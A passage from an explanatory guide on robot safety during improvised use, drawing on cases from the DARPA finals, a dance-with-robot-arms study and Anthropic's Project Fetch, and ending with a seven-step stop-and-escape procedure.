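*x* = *c* + *v* √(*z* / *g*) + *Fz* / *mg*

where *c* is the position of the centre of mass, *v* its horizontal speed, *z* its height, *F* the horizontal force on the robot, *m* its mass and *g* is 9.81 m/s². If the point moves outside the area around its feet, the robot will probably fall unless it steps or the force stops.

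Suppose a 150 kg humanoid, with its centre of mass 1 metre high, presses a drill against a wall with 150 newtons. The wall pushes back equally hard and shifts the robot's balance point 10 cm backwards. If the robot is also drifting backwards at 0.1 m/s, that adds 3 cm, for a total of 13 cm. If its heels are only 12 cm behind its centre of mass, it is about to fall, even though it is barely moving and may look fine on camera.

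Something similar happened on the second day, when the robot's right forearm failed as it began to cut, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. When the point left a safe region inside the outline of the feet, the software cancelled the arms' movements and froze the robot's posture but kept the balance controller running. Cutting the motor power would have made the robot fall. The operator then recovered the robot manually. Atkeson and colleagues credit this system with preventing two falls at the finals.

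IHMC's interface beeped when a point was about 2 cm out of place, beeped faster as the error grew, and stopped the arms automatically at 4 cm. The operators no longer had to check every arm movement several times for collisions. Beeping is a good way to help an operator who can't watch everything, because she can hear it while looking at another part of the screen.

#### When the link or the robot failed

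WPI-CMU lost its link for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, in an area where DARPA had promised full communication. The robot stood and waited, so the team lost only time. Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, fared worse when its link failed in the car. Atkeson and colleagues point out that CHIMP could easily have stopped the car by itself. Its team had apparently relied on DARPA's schedule for when the link would work. An operator planning an improvised run should assume that the link will fail at the worst point on the route, whatever the network's owner has promised.

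IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall* describes how, on the first day, people rushed in with a gantry to lift every fallen robot except CHIMP, which got up by itself. The rules allowed these rescues, but sending people into a radioactive building to do the same would have defeated the purpose of using a robot. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, of the robots that attempted every task, only CHIMP and their own would have been useful or perhaps even survived. They also thought none of the robots could have coped with Fukushima itself.

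Robots have improved since then. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that IHMC's newer humanoid, Alex, can go through a door automatically in tens of seconds with little attention from its operator, so the falls at the 2015 finals are a poor guide to how often a current robot would fall. Operators' mistakes have probably changed less, because people still hurry and miss things that aren't on their screens.

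### What the operator can't see

Atkeson and colleagues report that IHMC's robot fell again on the second day, while celebrating after it had finished the course. Its operators couldn't see it, so they could judge its balance only from their interface. On an improvised run, a person with a radio near the robot can warn the operator of things the interface doesn't show.

At the finals of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a competition for remotely operated robots, one team's robot flipped over because its operator reversed it without knowing there were boulders behind it. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) explains that an operator concentrating on a task finds it hard to notice anything else, especially with limited sensors.

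Sometimes nobody can say whether there was a danger. For *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), researchers interviewed the operators of robot teams after 16 search-and-rescue missions. One operator said the robots might have entered dangerous places without the operators realising. Operators also described letting the robots attempt difficult situations alone before stepping in. That can be sensible in an empty tunnel, where a mistake would only mean losing a robot. If a person were nearby, the operator would have to step in before knowing whether the robot could cope.

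An operator may also misunderstand what her controls will do. In *Hector UI*, Fabian and von Stryk (2023) describe a rescue robot interface they had used in several competitions. More than once, an operator thought the gamepad was controlling the arm when it was driving the robot, and the robot had minor collisions. They responded by giving arm control its own colour scheme across the whole screen.

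Their screen also has an emergency stop, but they advise using it only in non-critical situations because it depends on ordinary software and a standard network. The robot's hardware emergency stops work without either. In an unfamiliar place, people should therefore learn where the hardware button is before they learn to use the screen.

### An emergency stop in a dance studio

People sometimes choose to be close to a robot. In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) studied professional dancers, some of them disabled, who improvised with robot arms and deliberately touched them. The manufacturer had designed the arms for research and light industrial work. Some of the machinery rules may not cover studios and laboratories like the one used here, so the team had to work out much of its own protection.

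The full team of four dancers and eight researchers met for five three-day workshops. (The paper gives the total period as both 15 and 18 months.) In the third and fourth workshops, one dancer moved a robot arm by hand while a second robot arm copied it, and another dancer responded to the second arm. Each pair of dancer and robot had one person watching with a hand near a red emergency stop button. Others ran the software, repositioned the robots and directed the dance. The researchers filmed everything, extracted 60 clips, chose 13 for closer study and transcribed three.

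Each button holder was what this reference calls a stop attendant. The job was harder than watching for collisions, because contact was part of the dance. In one transcribed clip, an arm lightly hit a dancer's back while the arm's button holder watched, visibly distressed. She didn't press the button, because she thought the dancer had taken the risk deliberately. The dancer later called it one of the best moments with the robot, but the button holder was still asking afterwards whether she should have stopped it.

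#### Forty seconds

The emergency stop happened on 6 February 2024, while the team was testing a recorded movement before a dance. Someone had played the recording on the wrong arm. The two arms looked identical, but one stood in open space and the other was beside raised seating with an enclosing back.

| Seconds | The arm | The people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is moving through the recording | A dancer leans back on the cushions with their prostheses off, and the button holder watches with her hand ready |
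| 12 | Its end moves lower | The button holder shifts her gaze to follow it, and the software controller looks up |
| 20 | It keeps moving | The dancer draws in both arms and glances at the button holder, and the software controller makes a worried noise and stands up |
| 27 | It reaches its highest point and turns quickly towards the dancer's legs | |
| 29 | It is close to the dancer's left thigh | The button holder presses the button, and the arm stops with a loud clunk |
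| 34 | It is still | Somebody in the audience says "very close" |

The button holder pressed the button about two seconds after the arm turned towards the dancer, which is quick for a movement she had not expected. But the dancer and the software controller had already been visibly worried by second 20, and nobody spoke while the arm kept moving for another nine seconds. If the team had agreed that anyone could call "stop" at the first doubt, someone could have stopped the arm before it turned towards the dancer's legs.

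The dancer was most at risk but had no button and had to rely on a glance, which the button holder might have missed while watching the arm. The dancer pointed out afterwards that they had not been performing. Unlike a dancer who is on her feet and moving with the arm, someone resting on cushions has not accepted a risk and is not ready to dodge.

The button holder worried that she had not pressed the button properly. That doubt would be dangerous if it made someone check the button instead of the robot. A few practice presses on the real arm would show her how hard to push and what the stop sounds like. The team also discussed whether the holder should be an expert in robots or in dance. A robot expert may recognise a wrong movement sooner, but a dance expert may know which risks the dancer has chosen. For a recording test with no dancing, the robot expert seems the better choice.

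The stop appears to have been safe, since the arm halted without touching anyone. If the arm had stopped a second later, it might have locked against the dancer's thigh, with the leg pressed into the cushions. The crew would then have needed to know how to release the arm by hand.

#### How the cushions may have made it worse

The soft furniture was there partly for safety, but Benford and colleagues suggest it may have made the incident more dangerous by making it harder for the dancer to escape. Its back kept the dancer from moving backwards, and the dancer could not stand up quickly without their prostheses. The arm never touched the dancer, so nobody knows whether they would have got away if they had been on a bare floor.

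The suggestion is plausible because padding reduces the harm when somebody falls or gets knocked over, but does little against an arm that keeps pushing. A person sinking into a cushion also has nothing firm to push off from when trying to escape.

A team can check an escape route by comparing two times. The arm reaches the person after

*t* = *D* / *v*

where *D* is the distance between them and *v* is the arm's speed. If the arm is 1 metre away and moves at 0.5 m/s, the person has two seconds to notice it and get clear. They should try this with the power off, starting from the posture in which they will actually be sitting, without prostheses if they will be resting without them. If it takes five seconds, they should sit beyond the arm's reach while the robot runs anything new.

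One emergency stop in a hand-picked set of clips can't show how often such stops happen. Benford and colleagues conclude more broadly from the workshops that people should learn about a robot's safety partly by handling it and even by feeling it hit them, within safe limits. That seems reasonable for trained dancers and a light arm with a force limit, but it would be a bad way to learn about the 60 kg inspection robot. The researchers intend this to supplement briefings and risk assessments, not replace them.

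They also criticise how their robot arms froze without warning whenever a dancer moved them too fast. An arm that gradually stiffened near its limit would let people feel the limit before they reached it. This would be useful for any robot that people guide by hand, as long as the emergency stop remains immediate.

### Programs that nobody has tried

AI systems that write programs let people put robots to new uses within minutes. In an August 2025 experiment, eight researchers at the AI company Anthropic, none of them robotics experts, tried to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Only four of them could use the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

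It also nearly drove its robot into the other team. The team used a program that Claude had largely written to tell the robot to walk forwards at 1 m/s for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hurt anyone or damaged anything.

Anthropic calls this a human error of arithmetic. The sum was easy, but the command was also a poor one to give in a room full of people, because the robot would walk for five seconds whatever was in front of it. If a team has to use timed commands, it can at least limit them:

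*t* = (*D* − *s*) / *v*

where *D* is the distance to the nearest person or object and *s* is a margin that includes the stopping distance. With a table 4 metres away and a margin of 1.5 metres, the robot may walk for at most 2.5 seconds at 1 m/s. At 0.3 m/s, it could walk for about eight seconds, and someone could easily step out of its way. A better program would keep checking the robot's sensors and stop for obstacles.

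The people at the table were not watching the robot because they were struggling to connect to their own robots, and its footsteps startled them. The account doesn't mention a stop attendant or a stop button, and the organiser had to take hold of the moving robot to switch it off. That worked with a small robot, but fingers could be injured if they caught in a leg joint, and nobody should try it with a 60 kg robot.

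Both robots also had built-in behaviours from the manufacturer, including backflips, which startled many of the people present. Anyone trying out an unfamiliar robot should therefore assume that a single command may start a large movement, and should first test the robot with nobody within its reach.

#### When the model works alone

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) describes a second phase in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming by itself. A researcher connected the laptop to the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and the move to each new task. In three trials, the model averaged about 12 minutes for five tasks that had taken the earlier team, working with Claude, 264 minutes. It could move the robot behind the ball but could not control it well enough to bring the ball back.

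Approving each command is a safeguard, equivalent to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. If the researcher walks away, the model has to wait. But the speed at which the model writes code makes it hard to check each command properly. The model wrote about 1,045 lines of code. If it wrote them all in one 12-minute trial, the researcher would have had to read more than 85 lines a minute just to see each one once. Working out how far each command would move the robot would take much longer.

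Ilie and colleagues report no collisions and describe no stop button or stop attendant. They were measuring the model's ability, so they may have had someone ready to stop the robot without mentioning it. Anyone repeating the experiment should set limits that the model's program can't change. For example, the robot's own safety controller could cap its speed and stop it near obstacles. The researcher would then be approving a slow movement that someone can interrupt, which is much easier than judging whether a thousand lines of code are correct.

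### A procedure for improvised use

The plant manager with a flooded cellar can't do a full risk assessment before morning. The following procedure might take 20 minutes and covers the gaps found in the cases. With the details changed, it would also work for a demonstration, a rehearsal or a new program.

1. **Choose the safe state for this place.** Imagine the robot stopping at the worst point on its route. Decide what it should do there and how people would get it back. In the cellar, the robot should stop if it loses the link, with its rope attached. If the water is deep enough to reach the battery, it should not go in.
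2. **Cut the speed and the force.** Limit the inspection robot to 0.2 m/s and fold its arm unless it needs it. Set the limits in the safety controller, where the new program can't override them.
3. **Clear an escape route.** Keep everyone off the stairs below the robot. Elsewhere, each person near the robot should try leaving from where they will actually be, with the robot switched off.
4. **Appoint a stop attendant.** This person watches and does nothing else. In the cellar, the attendant can stand at the top of the stairs with a wireless stop, but won't be able to see round the corner. Beyond that point, only the operator is watching, so people must stay out.
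5. **Test the stop.** The attendant presses the real button while the robot moves slowly on level ground. The operator then disconnects the link on purpose, and everyone checks that the robot stops.
6. **Agree who may call a stop.** Anyone may say "stop", and the attendant presses the button without asking why. People who can't reach the attendant by voice need a radio. Nobody has to apologise for a false alarm.
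7. **Repeat the steps after every change.** A different program, robot, room, operator or piece of furniture counts as a change. If the robot is about to run a new program, run it first with its tracks off the floor or with nobody within reach.

The cases support some of these steps better than others, but none compares a crew that followed a step with one that did not.

| Step | Support from the cases |
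|---|---|
| Choose the safe state | Good. WPI-CMU's freeze prevented two falls, and Quince's failed cable left it where nobody could easily fetch it |
| Cut speed and force | Mixed. WPI-CMU went slowly and never fell, but found no falls that speed alone had caused. No case tested lower force |
| Clear an escape route | Weak. One dancer's seat may have hindered escape, but the arm stopped in time |
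| Appoint a stop attendant | Fair. The button holder stopped the arm in the studio, while Project Fetch relied on the organiser grabbing the robot |
| Test the stop | Weak. The button holder's doubt suggests that practice would help, but nobody measured it |
| Agree who may call a stop | Weak. Worried people stayed silent for nine seconds in the studio, but no case tested whether an agreed call would have stopped the robot sooner |
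| Repeat after every change | Good. A recording that suited one arm endangered a dancer beside its twin, and a slightly longer drill bit caused trouble for KAIST |

If somebody is trapped in the cellar and there are only two minutes, the manager should keep the first, fourth and fifth steps. They take the least time and show whether the robot can stop at all. The manager should also tell the rescuers that the other steps were skipped. Otherwise they may assume the robot is as safe in the cellar as it is upstairs.

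The procedure is for first or rare uses. If the manager expects to send the robot into the cellar again, somebody should survey the radio signal there, measure the stairs and write a proper risk assessment while the floor is dry.
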